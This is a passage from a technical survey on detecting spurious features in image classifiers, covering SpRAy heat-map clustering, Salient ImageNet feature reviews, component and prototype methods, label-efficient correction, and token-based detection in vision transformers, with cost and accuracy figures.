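| None | 0, 0, 2, 3, 3 |
| One weak link, with a weight of 0.1 | 0, 0.08, 2.05, 3, 3.07 |

Real heat maps rarely form completely separate groups, so usually only the first eigenvalue is exactly zero. But the jump from the second eigenvalue (0.08) to the third (2.05) still indicates two clusters. The eigenvectors also make the clusters easy to separate. Without the weak link, they can give each horse map the coordinates (1, 0) and each tag map the coordinates (0, 1).

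The procedure has three limits. First, it links each map to $k$ neighbours, so a group of $k$ or fewer maps always has links to maps outside the group. With $k = 7$, an artifact has to affect at least eight of 1,300 images, or 0.6%, to form a separate group.

Second, the grid records only where relevance is, and not what the image shows there. If each of two maps has one unit of relevance in a single cell, the distance between them is 0 when the cells coincide and $\sqrt{2}$ when they don't. Two such maps that mark the same watermark in different cells are therefore as far apart as one that marks a watermark and one that marks a horse in another cell.

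Third, SpRAy detects differences within a class. If the model relies on the same watermark in every image, there may be only one cluster and no eigengap. A small random sample covers this case, since reviewing five maps per class gives a 95% chance of seeing any artifact that affects at least 45% of the images.

### Four ways to recognise a horse

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to the PASCAL VOC 2007 test images. For the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps, the eigenvalues jumped after the third and fourth values, and the clusters showed four strategies:

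- detecting a horse and rider
- detecting the source tag in upright photographs
- detecting hurdles and other signs of a riding competition
- detecting the source tag in wide photographs

The tag probably produced two clusters because its position on the grid depends on the shape of the photograph.

For the neural network's horse heat maps, the largest gap between eigenvalues came after the first, which indicates a single cluster. The same was true when the researchers clustered the photographs without heat maps. That clustering arranged the photographs by scene and colour, because the tag covers too few pixels to make two pictures look alike. The tag stood out only in the heat maps of the classifier that relied on it.

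Lapuschkin and colleagues already knew about the source tag, so the horse result is a check on the method and not a discovery. They also examined whether comparing the two models' accuracy could have revealed the tag. The models differed most on classes such as birds, dogs and sheep, so the comparison would have directed a reviewer elsewhere. When the researchers split the horse images by whether they had a tag, the Fisher vector classifier recognised a much larger share of the tagged images than of the untagged ones, while the network's results hardly changed.

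Splitting the images by a suspected feature can also mislead. Hurdles seemed to affect the network's results too, but its heat maps marked the horse and rider, not the hurdle. Photographs with hurdles often show a horse from the front, mid-jump, so the pose may explain the difference.

### The padding around aeroplanes

SpRAy also helped the researchers find an artifact they had not known about. The neural network accepts only square images, so they had scaled each photograph to 256 pixels on its longer side and filled the remaining space by repeating the pixels at the border. Around a photograph of an aeroplane in the sky, this usually produces plain blue bands.

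The eigenvalues for the aeroplane class had large gaps, and one of the clusters contained maps that marked these bands. When the researchers changed how they padded the images, the network's output changed considerably, which confirmed that the network relied on the padding. They had missed this artifact when they reviewed all 20 classes by hand. They may have missed it because a blue band next to an aeroplane looks like more sky, and relevance on the sky seems less strange than relevance on a copyright tag.

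This is good evidence that clustering can reveal artifacts people overlook, but a single case doesn't show how many others both the reviewers and SpRAy missed.

### Ranking 1,000 classes

A person can compare the eigenvalues of 20 classes by eye, but doing this for the 1,000 classes in ImageNet is difficult. Anders and colleagues therefore extended SpRAy with a separability score $\tau$, which ranks the classes by how clearly their heat maps fall into groups.

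The score comes from Fisher discriminant analysis, a standard method for separating labelled groups. For a clustering with $K$ clusters, it compares the scatter within the clusters with the scatter between them:

$$S^{(w)} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{x_i \in c_k}(x_i-\mu_k)(x_i-\mu_k)^{\top} \qquad S^{(b)} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}(\mu_k-\mu)(\mu_k-\mu)^{\top}$$

Here $x_i$ is the position of map $i$ in the eigenvector coordinates, $\mu_k$ is the mean of cluster $c_k$, and $\mu$ is the mean of all the maps. The separability $R$ is high when $S^{(b)}$ is large compared with $S^{(w)}$. With only one coordinate, it is simply a ratio:

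| Positions of four maps in two clusters | Within | Between | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1; 9 and 10 | 1 | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| 0 and 3; 7 and 10 | 9 | 24.5 | 2.7 |

Because nobody knows the right number of clusters in advance, $\tau$ is the average over a set $\mathbb{K}$ of different clusterings:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{K}|}\sum_{C \in \mathbb{K}} R(C)$$

Anders and colleagues first tested the score on handwritten digits. They trained ten networks, each with about 20% of a different digit's images coloured. For six of the digits, the heat maps split clearly and $\tau$ was high. Five of those six networks had 98% to 99% accuracy on uncoloured images but less than 30% when every validation image was coloured, so they had learned to rely on the colour.

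The score also missed a case. The network trained with coloured eights often mistook other coloured digits for eights, but its $\tau$ was close to zero. A fifth of the eights were coloured, so rarity doesn't explain the failure.

Searching a network's activations for outliers can miss a confounder, which suggests why clustering needs heat maps. Anders and colleagues added a small grey patch to 25% of the aeroplane images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and trained a network on the collection. When they searched the activations for the altered images, the method performed about as well as guessing, with an AUC only slightly above 0.5. It reached an AUC of 1.0 when they used the same patch as a backdoor and relabelled the altered images as "aeroplane", probably because a frog labelled as an aeroplane is an obvious outlier. They did not run SpRAy on these images, so the experiment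 does not show that clustering heat maps would have succeeded.

### How well the ranking predicts artifacts

To check the ranking on ImageNet, Anders and colleagues reviewed three sets of classes by hand: the 20 with the highest $\tau$, the 20 with the lowest, and 63 chosen at random. They judged whether each class contained a likely artifact, then calculated how well $\tau$ separated the classes with an artifact from those without in each set.

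The AUC was high among the top 20 but close to random in the other two sets. Anders and colleagues conclude that a high score is an excellent indicator of an artifact, but a low score doesn't rule one out.

The result for the random classes is less encouraging than that summary. Those classes covered the whole range of scores, so $\tau$ should have worked there too if it ranked all 1,000 classes well. But artifacts were rare in that set, which makes its AUC imprecise. The researchers also judged the classes themselves, and they call their judgment subjective. The evidence supports starting a review with the highest-ranked classes, but it doesn't justify stopping there.

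### Artifacts in ImageNet

The highest-ranked ImageNet classes and their most distinct clusters led Anders and colleagues to a range of suspected artifacts that VGG-16 may rely on:

| Class | What the images in the cluster had in common |
|---|---|
| Garbage truck | The same watermark |
| Carton | Chinese characters across the centre, and a small watermark at the bottom right |
| Stole (a long scarf) | Mannequin heads; rounded image corners |
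| Jigsaw puzzle | A pattern of puzzle pieces printed over the picture |
| Laptop | Lids drawn by computer from the same angle on a white background |
| Mountain bike | A grey border and a watermark |
| Swimming trunks | Men's upper bodies |

The small watermark on the carton images also appeared in many other classes.

Anders and colleagues inserted some of these artifacts into all the validation images of 100 classes to measure their effect. The puzzle pattern made accuracy collapse, while the garbage truck watermark, the rounded corners and the small carton watermark had only slight effects. They suggest that cropping during training often removed the small carton watermark. A distinct cluster can therefore identify a feature that the model barely uses, so the reviewer still needs an intervention test.

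Clusters can also be distinct for good reasons. For swimming trunks, the researchers divided the maps into 32 clusters and ranked them by how much each contributed to $\tau$. The first two clusters contained valid pictures of swimming trunks, and the third contained the upper bodies. A reviewer who looked only at the most distinct cluster would have missed the upper bodies.

SpRAy can also find artifacts that change position, such as the upper bodies. Anders and colleagues clustered relevance at deeper layers of the network as well as at the pixels. Deeper layers respond to patterns wherever they appear, so two images of a man's chest can have similar relevance in those layers even if their pixel maps look different. The swimming trunks class separated best at an intermediate layer, while the laptop lids and the mountain bike border separated best at the pixels.

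Anders and colleagues also examined two specialised datasets with artifacts, which they describe as already known, so clustering did not discover them. In ISIC 2019, a collection of skin images, coloured plasters appear beside some of the harmless moles. In Adience, a collection of faces, shirt collars appear much more often on men than on women.

They tested whether networks relied on the plasters and collars. When they shifted a network's activations towards the plaster direction, the average probability it gave to "harmless mole" rose from 0.51 to 0.94, while the probability of the correct class fell from 0.97 to 0.11. A similar shift towards the collar direction raised the probability of "male" from 0.51 to 0.94. The collar result is harder to interpret because the direction also seemed to include uncovered ears.

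### How much reviewing time clustering can save

Suppose the maps of each class form four clusters, as they did for the horses, and a reviewer looks at five maps from each. At the earlier rate of 45 seconds and $0.10 per map, the cost for ImageNet would be:

| Classes reviewed | Clusters per class | Maps | Time | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 4 | 20,000 | 250 hours | $2,000 |
| All 1,000 | 32 | 160,000 | 2,000 hours | $16,000 |
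| 50 with the highest $\tau$ | 4 | 1,000 | 12.5 hours | $100 |
| 50 with the highest $\tau$ | 32 | 8,000 | 100 hours | $800 |

Reviewing a random sample of 299 heat maps per class takes 3,740 hours and costs $29,900. With four clusters per class, SpRAy would reduce both by 93%, or by more than 99% if only the 50 highest-ranked classes were reviewed. With 32 clusters per class, it would reduce them by only 47%.

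These figures hold only if the artifact has its own cluster. If 13 of a class's 1,300 images contain a watermark and SpRAy puts their heat maps in a separate cluster, every map the reviewer opens from that cluster shows the watermark. If the 13 maps are spread evenly over four large clusters, the reviewer's 20 maps are no better than a random sample and have an 18% chance of including any of the 13.

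Reviewing 50 classes also leaves the other 950 unchecked. A reviewer could add five random maps from every class to catch the most common artifacts, which would take about 63 hours and cost $500.

### A test with known groups

Delzer and Bender tested whether SpRAy could sort the images of each class by the value of a confounder, because many methods for correcting a model need images labeled with that value. They used datasets in which they knew the value for every image.

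Most of their datasets had 1,000 images in two classes of 500. The symmetric version split one class 490 to 10 and the other 10 to 490, the same proportions as in the earlier table of horses and source tags. The asymmetric version split one class evenly and the other 490 to 10. Each small group therefore made up 2% of its class, compared with about 20% for the source tag on horses and the coloured digits.

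The datasets varied in difficulty:

- Squares consists of artificial images of a small red square. The brightness of the square determines the class, and the brightness of the background is the confounder.
- CelebA Smiling is the set of portraits whose watermark is usually bolder on smiling people.
- CelebA Blond consists of portraits in which gender correlates with hair colour.
- Camelyon17 consists of tissue images from two hospitals, whose images have different colour casts.

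The table shows what share of the images that SpRAy assigned to each group really belonged there.

| Dataset and version | Groups of 10 images | Larger groups |
|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 100%, 81.8% | 100%, 99.8% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 100% | 99.2%, 98.4%, 99.8% |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | 20.0%, 58.3% | 99.1%, 99.4% |
| CelebA Smiling, asymmetric | No usable labels | No usable labels |
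| CelebA Blond, both versions | No usable labels | No usable labels |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 72.7% in one class, no usable labels in the other | 99.6% in one class, no usable labels in the other |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 81.8% | 71.3%, 64.5%, 99.8% |

In a class split 490 to 10, assigning every image to the large group would be 98% accurate, so the figures near 99% are less impressive than they look. The small groups are a better test, and only Squares did consistently well on them. For the ovarian follicles, which had larger minority groups, accuracy ranged from 63.4% to 96.5%.

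The watermark result surprised Delzer and Bender, because SpRAy's showcase example had been a watermark-like tag. But every portrait in their dataset had a watermark, and only its opacity varied. The heat maps therefore had to differ in how strongly or in which direction they marked the same corner, rather than in whether they marked it.

### Labelling images and finding the confounder

SpRAy put 30 non-smiling portraits in the cluster that should have held the 10 with a bold watermark, and six of the 30 had one. That 20% share is poor for labelling portraits but less so for detecting the watermark, because it is ten times the 2% expected in a random sample of the class.

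A reviewer who opened five random maps from this cluster would have a 70% chance of seeing at least one of the six portraits, compared with about 10% for five random maps from the whole class. The chance of seeing three or more in the five maps from the cluster would be 4%, so a reviewer who needs several examples to recognise a pattern would probably still miss it.

In this dataset, ordinary heat maps clearly mark the watermark, so a reviewer could discover that the network relied on it without the cluster. Delzer and Bender tested whether SpRAy could find the exceptions to this pattern, which is harder than noticing the pattern itself. Their results are strong evidence against using SpRAy to label small groups automatically, but weaker evidence against using it to find artifacts.

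The failures on gender and colour cast are more serious for detection, because a person can't easily recognise these confounders in a heat map either. Delzer and Bender argue that relevance from deeper layers should help separate features that overlap in the image, but when they tried this, they still got no usable clusters for gender.

### Drawing the clusters by hand

Even the successful results in the table required a person to draw the clusters. Delzer and Bender tried four standard clustering algorithms, which almost never produced usable labels. DBSCAN, which looks for dense regions of points, occasionally gave acceptable results. They suspect that the extreme difference in size between the groups caused the failures.

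They therefore used ViRelAy, a review tool that displays the heat maps as points, with similar maps close together. A person can select a group of points, look at the corresponding images and heat maps, and mark the group as a cluster. On Squares, the clusters people marked matched the true groups almost perfectly, while most of the automatic ones did not.

The display's appearance depends on the method that arranges the points. UMAP separated the groups more sharply but tended to break the large group into pieces, which could be mistaken for extra strategies. Another method, t-SNE, usually arranged the images smoothly by the value of the confounder, without a clear border between the groups. Delzer and Bender recommend looking at several displays together.

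The choice of layer mattered even more. For Squares, an intermediate layer gave two clear clusters, while a layer near the output split the large group into fragments. For the other datasets, the last layers usually worked best. The clarity of the heat maps did not predict the quality of the clusters. Clear maps of the portraits often produced poor clusters, while less readable maps of the squares produced good ones.

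Someone therefore has to try many settings and judge the results by eye. Delzer and Bender doubt that a person who didn't already know the confounder could have found the same clusters. They knew which confounder they were looking for, so their results may be better than an auditor would get.

This work also reduces the time that clustering saves. Suppose a reviewer tries five layers, three numbers of eigenvectors and two kinds of display for each class. At one minute for each of the 30 resulting displays, 1,000 classes would take 500 hours, twice the 250 hours needed to review four clusters per class. The time per display is only a guess, but preparing the clusters can take longer than reviewing them.

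### Clusters that show something else

Sometimes SpRAy produced clear clusters based on a feature that Delzer and Bender had not intended to study. In Camelyon17, a few images from one hospital had a black bar covering part of the picture. All happened to be in the healthy class, and their maps formed a more distinct cluster than the one for colour cast. In CelebA Blond, SpRAy often grouped the portraits by background colour instead of gender.

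When a minority group has only ten images, an accidental pattern can easily be more uniform than the confounder of interest. The black bar looks similar in every image that contains it, while ten men with blond hair may have little else in common.

These clusters fail as labels for colour cast or gender, but they are useful leads for someone auditing the model, because the bar and the background were each tied to a class by accident. Delzer and Bender did not test whether removing the bar or changing the background altered the predictions, so neither feature is a confirmed confounder.

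## Reviewing learned features instead of individual samples

Clustering reduces the number of heat maps a person opens, but the person still judges individual images and often has to draw the clusters too. A reviewer can instead judge the network's internal features. A network that relies on a source tag usually has an internal value that rises when the tag is present. If a reviewer recognises the tag in the few images where this value is highest, a computer can use the value to look for the tag in every other image.

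Each verdict applies to a class-feature pair, because the same feature can be valid for one class and a confounder for another. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a feature that responds to flowers is good evidence for "daisy" but not for "monarch butterfly".

### How Salient ImageNet chooses and displays features

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, tried this on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, a common type of network. They treated each of the 2,048 neurons in its last layer before the class scores as one feature. Their network was trained adversarially, on images with small changes designed to fool it. In networks trained this way, a single neuron more often corresponds to something a person can recognise.

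Nobody can review 2,048 features for every class, so Singla and Feizi ranked them by importance:

$$I_{ij} = w_{ij}\,\bar{r}_{ij}$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight from feature $j$ to the score of class $i$, and $\bar{r}_{ij}$ is the feature's mean activation over the training images that the network assigns to that class. Their product is the weight times value of a linear model, averaged over those images. They kept the five highest-ranked features for each class.

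For each feature, crowd workers saw 15 pictures:

- the five images of the class that activate the feature most
- a heat map for each, which marks where in the image the feature is active
- an amplified version of each, which the computer has altered to activate the feature more strongly

The amplified versions help when a heat map covers two things. In one example, the map covered both a cougar and wires, and the amplified image showed that the feature responds to the wires.

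A second panel described the class with a definition and three ordinary photographs. The workers chose whether the highlighted area was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. They also gave a reason and rated their confidence. Five workers answered each task, and a feature counted as spurious if most chose "separate object" or "background", and as core if most chose the main object.

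The wording of the question affected the workers' answers. In a pilot study, Singla and Feizi defined a spurious feature as one that could be removed without changing the label. Workers then marked limbs as spurious for dogs, because a dog without visible limbs is still recognisable. In the final version, Singla and Feizi asked only whether the feature is part of the object.

### What the workers found

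The first study covered 232 classes, chosen mainly from those with the highest and lowest accuracy. Each class had five features, which made 1,160 tasks. The workers judged 160 of the features spurious, and 93 classes had at least one spurious feature. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five features were spurious.

These verdicts concern the adversarially trained network, so Singla and Feizi also tested an ordinary ResNet-50. They added random noise to the area that a feature's heat map marked and measured the drop in accuracy. Noise weakens the evidence in that area without removing pixels that would then need to be replaced.

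Accuracy on the class "drake" was 95.4% before noise was added. It fell by at least 41.5 percentage points when noise covered any of the spurious features, such as water, but by no more than 4.6 points when noise covered a core feature, such as the bird's head. The network therefore depended more on the surroundings than on the bird. For "bullet train", noise on a spurious feature lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points, even though that feature ranked first in importance for the class. A feature labeled spurious therefore still has to be tested by intervention, as does a suspicious heat map.

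### The cost of reviewing 5,000 features

*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the review to the other 768 classes. Workers judged 3,840 more features and found 468 spurious. Across all 1,000 classes, 630 of the 5,000 features were spurious, and 357 classes had at least one.

The 137 workers in the extension completed an average of 140.15 tasks each, or about 19,200 answers, which matches five answers for each of the 3,840 features. At $0.10 per answer, the extension cost $1,920 before platform fees, which at $8 an hour is about 240 hours of work.

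The same rates give an estimate for all 1,000 classes, which the table compares with the cost of reviewing random samples of heat maps.

| Review of 1,000 classes | Answers | Time | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five features per class, five workers each | 25,000 | 313 hours | $2,500 |
| 299 heat maps per class, one reader | 299,000 | 3,740 hours | $29,900 |
| 299 heat maps per class, five readers | 1,495,000 | 18,700 hours | $149,500 |

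Reviewing features appears to take one-twelfth as long as having one person read the heat maps, but the table is based on the earlier assumption of 45 seconds per heat map. At 5 seconds each, one reader could finish the sample in 415 hours, about a third longer than the feature review. If five people each read every heat map at that speed, their combined hours would still be almost seven times those of the feature review.

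Developers may also need to repeat a feature review less often than a heat map review. Wang and colleagues compared 89 models and found that spurious features tended to affect the same classes in all of them. They conclude that the training data influence these biases far more than the training method does. A developer who retrains a network on the same data could therefore reuse most of the verdicts, although the new model may rely on something the old one did not use.

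### Applying a verdict to the rest of the images

The workers judged each feature from the five images that activated it most strongly, but ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class. Their verdict applies to the lower-ranked images only if the feature responds to the same thing in them.

In the first study, Singla and Feizi checked whether the heat maps for each spurious feature marked the same thing across the 65 images of a class with the highest activation. For each feature, they collected five new answers from workers, who compared the heat maps of the top five of these images with those of the bottom five. For 152 of the 160 features, most workers said that both sets marked the same thing.

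The extension covered the top 260 images, a fifth of the class, and showed workers 15 heat maps per feature. The maps agreed for 96.5% of core features but only 86.8% of spurious ones, so for about one spurious feature in eight, a person cannot safely apply the verdict even to the top fifth of the class. This check required 25,000 answers, which would double the $2,500 cost of the review at the same pay rate.

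Wang and colleagues used the verdicts to rank every image in a class by what they call its spuriosity:

$$\text{spuriosity}(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}(c)|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{S}(c)} \frac{r_i(x)-\mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}}$$

$\mathcal{S}(c)$ is the set of spurious features for class $c$, and $r_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$ on image $x$. Subtracting the class mean $\mu_{ic}$ and dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma_{ic}$ puts the features on the same scale. Otters in water rank highest and otters on land rank lowest. All 89 models were less accurate overall on low-spuriosity images, and this comparison gives a rough substitute for group accuracy without group labels.

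The same study made the method easier to use on other datasets. The researchers kept the features of a network trained on ImageNet and fitted only a new final layer, which can take minutes, instead of training a new network adversarially. This revealed features that respond to the background in Waterbirds, and a feature for suits and ties in the class "male" in a collection of faces labelled by gender.

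### Components that combine several neurons

A list of the five most important neurons can contain near-duplicates. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) reports this for the class "hummingbird", where the top neurons all responded to similar images and none revealed that networks also rely on the bird feeder.

Their alternative applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to each class separately. Let $\psi_j(x)$ be neuron $j$'s contribution to the class score, its weight times its activation. The method computes the principal directions $v_l$ of these contributions over the training images of the class. The contribution of component $l$ to the score of image $x$ is then

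$$\alpha_l(x) = \Big(\sum_j v_{lj}\Big)\; v_l^{\top}\big(\psi(x)-\bar\psi\big)$$

where $\bar\psi$ is the class average. Adding up all the $\alpha_l(x)$ and a constant gives the class score exactly.

Suppose two neurons both respond to a bird feeder and always rise together. A single component with direction $(0.71, 0.71)$ can represent both. If each neuron contributes 1 point more than average to an image, the component contributes $1.41 \times 1.41 = 2$ points, the same total as the two neurons. A reviewer then has to look at the feeder only once instead of twice.

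Ranking by variance also favours different features from ranking by the mean. Take a horse class in which three features vary independently, so that each one is its own component:

| Feature | Contribution when present | Share of images | Mean contribution | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse shape | 0.8 | 100% | 0.80 | 0 |
| Fence | 0.5 | 10% | 0.05 | 0.0225 |
| Source tag | 2.0 | 1% | 0.02 | 0.0396 |

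The source tag contributes a lot to a few images and nothing to the rest, so it has the highest variance but the lowest mean. It disappears from an averaged heat map for the same reason.

Neuhaus and colleagues computed the 128 components with the highest variance for each class. For each component, they started with a plain grey image and changed it to increase the component's contribution. They kept the ten components whose final images the network assigned to the class most confidently. If one of these images shows a feeder and no bird, the feeder alone may be enough for the network to classify an image as "hummingbird".

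A machine learning researcher viewed each generated image with the five strongest training images and a Grad-CAM map for each of the six. A component counted as spurious only if the generated image mostly showed something other than the class object, the training images consistently showed the same thing, and the maps mostly marked it. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. The researcher marked 337 components as spurious, and a second person removed 15, leaving 322 in 233 classes. The second person checked only the marked components, so any spurious components the researcher had missed remained undetected.

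The 13 hours are far less than the 313 for the crowd review, and would cost only about $2,400 even at the radiologist's pay used earlier. But 45 seconds for ten components leaves 4.5 seconds for each. That is probably enough time to reject an obvious bird feeder, but not to recognise an unfamiliar artifact in a tissue image.

To confirm the findings, Neuhaus and colleagues looked for real photographs that contained the spurious feature but not the object. They found photographs of feeders without birds that four networks classified as hummingbirds, and photographs of graffiti that the networks classified as freight cars. This test resembles pasting a source tag on a car, but without the side effects of editing. They used 100 of the features to build a test set, with 75 photographs for each feature.

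The *Salient ImageNet* crowd review had reported no spurious feature for 46 of these 100 classes. This shows that the top five neurons miss many spurious features, but not which method is better, because Neuhaus and colleagues chose the 100 classes from their own findings and looked at ten components instead of five neurons. The crowd review found more spurious features overall, partly because it didn't require a feature to trigger the class on its own.

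### Prototypes of whole predictions

A reviewer can also judge combinations of features. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) defines a prototype as a prediction strategy, illustrated by example predictions. According to Pahde and colleagues, the method computes the relevance of every neuron in a layer for each image of a class, then fits a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the data as several overlapping clouds of points. The centre of each cloud is a prototype. The reviewer sees the images nearest to it and the features that matter most there.

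This approach is close to SpRAy on a deeper layer, but it also describes common strategies, while SpRAy reviewers mainly look for outliers. In one example, Pahde and colleagues added constant noise to half of the electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) for one condition. The affected recordings formed a group in the SpRAy display but were too numerous to look like outliers. One prototype clearly represented the noise and covered 50% of the test recordings for that condition.

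The method worked less well for pacemakers, which appear more often in chest X-rays of people with an enlarged heart. The pacemakers were spread over several prototypes, so no one prototype stood out. A reviewer would have had to notice them among the features instead.

The three methods require different numbers of judgments:

| Method | What a person sees for each item | Judgments per class |
|---|---|---|
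| Single neurons, Singla and Feizi | 5 images, 5 heat maps, 5 amplified images | 25 (5 features, 5 workers) |
| Components, Neuhaus and colleagues | 1 generated image, 5 training images, 6 heat maps | 10 |
| Prototypes, as shown by Pahde and colleagues | 4 to 6 images and the main features | 1 per prototype |

### Why correction needs more labels than detection

A reviewer needs a few clear examples to find an artifact and can then stop. But correcting the model often requires someone to label the artifact throughout the dataset, and some methods also need its exact position.

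| Correction method | What a person must provide |
|---|---|
| Group DRO | A group label for every training and validation image |
| Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), which penalises the network for using marked pixels | A mask of the artifact in each affected image |
| ClArC, which corrects the network along a concept activation vector | Yes-or-no artifact labels |
| SpuFix, by Neuhaus and colleagues | The verdict on each component |

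The skin image collection ISIC 2019 has 25,331 images. At 45 seconds per image, a dermatologist would need 317 hours to check them all for rulers and plasters, which would cost about $49,000 in pay. Checking a random sample of 299 would cost less than $600. Masks would cost more per image, because drawing an outline takes longer than answering yes or no.

SpuFix avoids the labels by removing the positive contributions of spurious components from the class score:

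$$f_k^{\text{fix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in \mathcal{S}_k} \max\{\alpha_l(x),\, 0\}$$

where $\mathcal{S}_k$ contains the components that a person judged spurious for class $k$. Neuhaus and colleagues measured how well a network's class score separates real objects from photographs of the spurious feature alone. For their adversarially trained network, the mean AUC rose from 0.630 to 0.763, while ordinary accuracy fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. For the most accurate network they list, the AUC rose only from 0.919 to 0.925. So the method is very cheap, but it doesn't remove the need for labels when a network has to learn a different strategy.

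### From a few examples to a labelled dataset

Pahde and colleagues use the ranking described earlier to reduce the labelling for the other methods. The ranking gives each image the bias score $\mathbf{h}^{\top}\mathbf{a}(x)$. They can take the first examples from a SpRAy cluster or a prototype. They then check the highest-scoring images and refit the direction $\mathbf{h}$, repeating both steps until the labels stop changing.

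The computer then locates the artifact in each affected image. The method treats the bias score as the output to explain. It gives each neuron its share of the score,

$$R_j = a_j(x)\,h_j,$$

and uses LRP to pass these shares back to the pixels. The shares add up to the bias score, just as ordinary relevance adds up to the class score. The resulting heat map marks what made the image look affected, whatever class the network predicted. A standard thresholding method can turn it into a mask.

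Suppose a collection has 10,000 images and 200 contain a ruler. If 190 of these are among the 400 highest-scoring images, a person can find those 190 by checking 400 images instead of 10,000. At 45 seconds each, this takes 5 hours instead of 125. The person would still miss the other ten, and could not estimate how many they had missed without checking a sample of the remaining images.

### How well the ranking finds affected images

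Pahde and colleagues tested their framework on four medical datasets, three of images and one of electrocardiograms. They report ranking results only for the image datasets, which are ISIC 2019, HyperKvasir (images from inside the digestive tract) and CheXpert (chest X-rays). The table gives the average precision for one layer of a ResNet-50, using either a concept activation vector or the single neuron that did best on validation images.

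| Artifact | Origin | Concept activation vector | Best single neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaster, ISIC 2019 | Real | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Ruler, ISIC 2019 | Real | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Black microscope border, ISIC 2019 | Inserted | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Timestamp, HyperKvasir | Inserted | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Pacemaker, CheXpert | Real | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Raised brightness, CheXpert | Inserted | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The vector did better for all six artifacts in this layer, sometimes by a wide margin. But in the next layer, a single neuron reached 0.95 for pacemakers, compared with 0.77 for the vector.

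Much of this difference doesn't show in the AUC. The single neuron in the table had a high AUC for pacemakers, 0.94. But if 100 of 10,000 images contain a pacemaker, an affected image still ranks below 6% of the clean ones on average, or 594 images. An annotator working from the top of the list would spend most of the time on clean images.

These results are good evidence that a fitted direction can rank new images well. They don't show how much work the whole loop takes when it starts from a few examples, because Pahde and colleagues don't report how many images people inspected or how many rounds they needed. The scores for real artifacts may be slightly too low, since some highly ranked images labelled "clean" contained a ruler or pacemaker.

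### Whether computed masks are good enough

Pahde and colleagues measured how well each computed mask overlapped the true one, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). The best score was 0.68 for the timestamp but only 0.16 for the microscope border. The masks covered only the inner edge of the black border because the networks responded to that edge and not to the whole dark area.

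Poor masks may still be useful for correction. Pahde and colleagues applied RRR with three kinds of mask and measured accuracy on test images that all contained the artifact:

| Masks used for correction | VGG-16, microscope | VGG-16, timestamp | ResNet-50, microscope | ResNet-50, timestamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 25% | 67% | 28% | 62% |
| Computed heat maps | 70% | 94% | 44% | 77% |
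| Computed heat maps with a threshold | 73% | 95% | 43% | 76% |
| True masks | 73% | 96% | 51% | 82% |

For VGG-16, the computed masks worked almost as well as the true ones, even for the microscope border. For ResNet-50, they gave 65% to 75% of the improvement from the true masks. This suggests that a person often doesn't need to draw the masks, although the researchers had inserted both artifacts in a consistent form.

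ClArC doesn't need masks. One version of it raised ResNet-50's accuracy to 76% on the microscope images and 96% on the timestamp images, better than RRR with true masks. It also works when the confounder is raised brightness, which has no location to mask.

### Artifacts that a feature review can miss

A person who judges a feature from its top five images sees only its strongest response. If a neuron responds to both source tags and white fences, all five images may show fences. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that a ResNet-50 has only 2,048 neurons for 1,000 classes, so some neurons count as core or spurious for several classes whose images look quite different. Combining neurons into components or concept activation vectors reduces this problem, but the results can also mix an artifact with a valid feature.

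Artifacts may also fall outside a class's top five features. Singla and Feizi found at least 19 spurious features at each rank from one to five, and more at ranks four and five than at ranks one to three. They conclude that a thorough review may need to go further down the list. Reviewing ten features per class instead of five would double the crowdsourcing cost to $5,000, and rare artifacts could still be missing because the ranking uses the mean.

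Singla and Feizi also warn that their displays may not reveal confounders that have no specific location in an image, such as gender or race. The evidence on this is mixed. On portraits labelled by hair colour, Wang and colleagues found features that responded to faces instead of hair. The heat maps marked only the face, but the people in the highest-ranked images shared a similar skin colour that the people in the lowest-ranked images did not have. Comparing both ends of the ranking revealed a confounder that the heat maps alone would have left unclear.

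Raised brightness was harder to recognise. Pahde and colleagues struggled to interpret the features that responded to it, even though they had added the brightness themselves. A concept activation vector ranked the brightened X-rays perfectly, so the network's activations did contain information about brightness. But someone had to suspect brightness before the computer could find the affected images.

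The crowd workers were asked whether a feature belongs to the object, so their answers also can't identify a confounder that does. If a network classifies ovarian follicles by their size, the heat maps mark the follicle, and the workers would correctly answer "main object". The feature would then count as core, and the wrong criterion would be approved for every image in the class.

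## Automating the search and the judgment

A person reviewing heat maps or features has to notice what the model relies on, such as the water around a boat, and judge whether that is a valid reason for the decision. A computer can do much of the noticing, because this only requires measuring how the model works or how its output changes. The judgment depends on what the model is for, and neither the network nor its training data contains that information. Automated methods therefore need a substitute for human judgment, such as an outline of the object or a language model's opinion.

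### Influence inside and outside the bounding box

A vision transformer is a network that cuts an image into square patches, called tokens, and processes them as a set. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, use this property to look for confounders. Their networks divide each image into 196 tokens of 16 by 16 pixels. For every image, the method

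1. records the network's confidence $\hat{y}$ in the correct class;
2. removes token $k$, runs the network again and records the new confidence $\hat{y}_{-k}$;
3. computes the token's influence, $\Delta_k = \hat{y} - \hat{y}_{-k}$, and repeats this for all 196 tokens;
4. compares the tokens outside the object's bounding box with those inside.

A transformer can process an image with a missing token, so nothing has to fill the gap. This avoids a common side effect of editing images. The last step produces two versions of a token spuriosity index (TSI), one based on averages and one on maximums:

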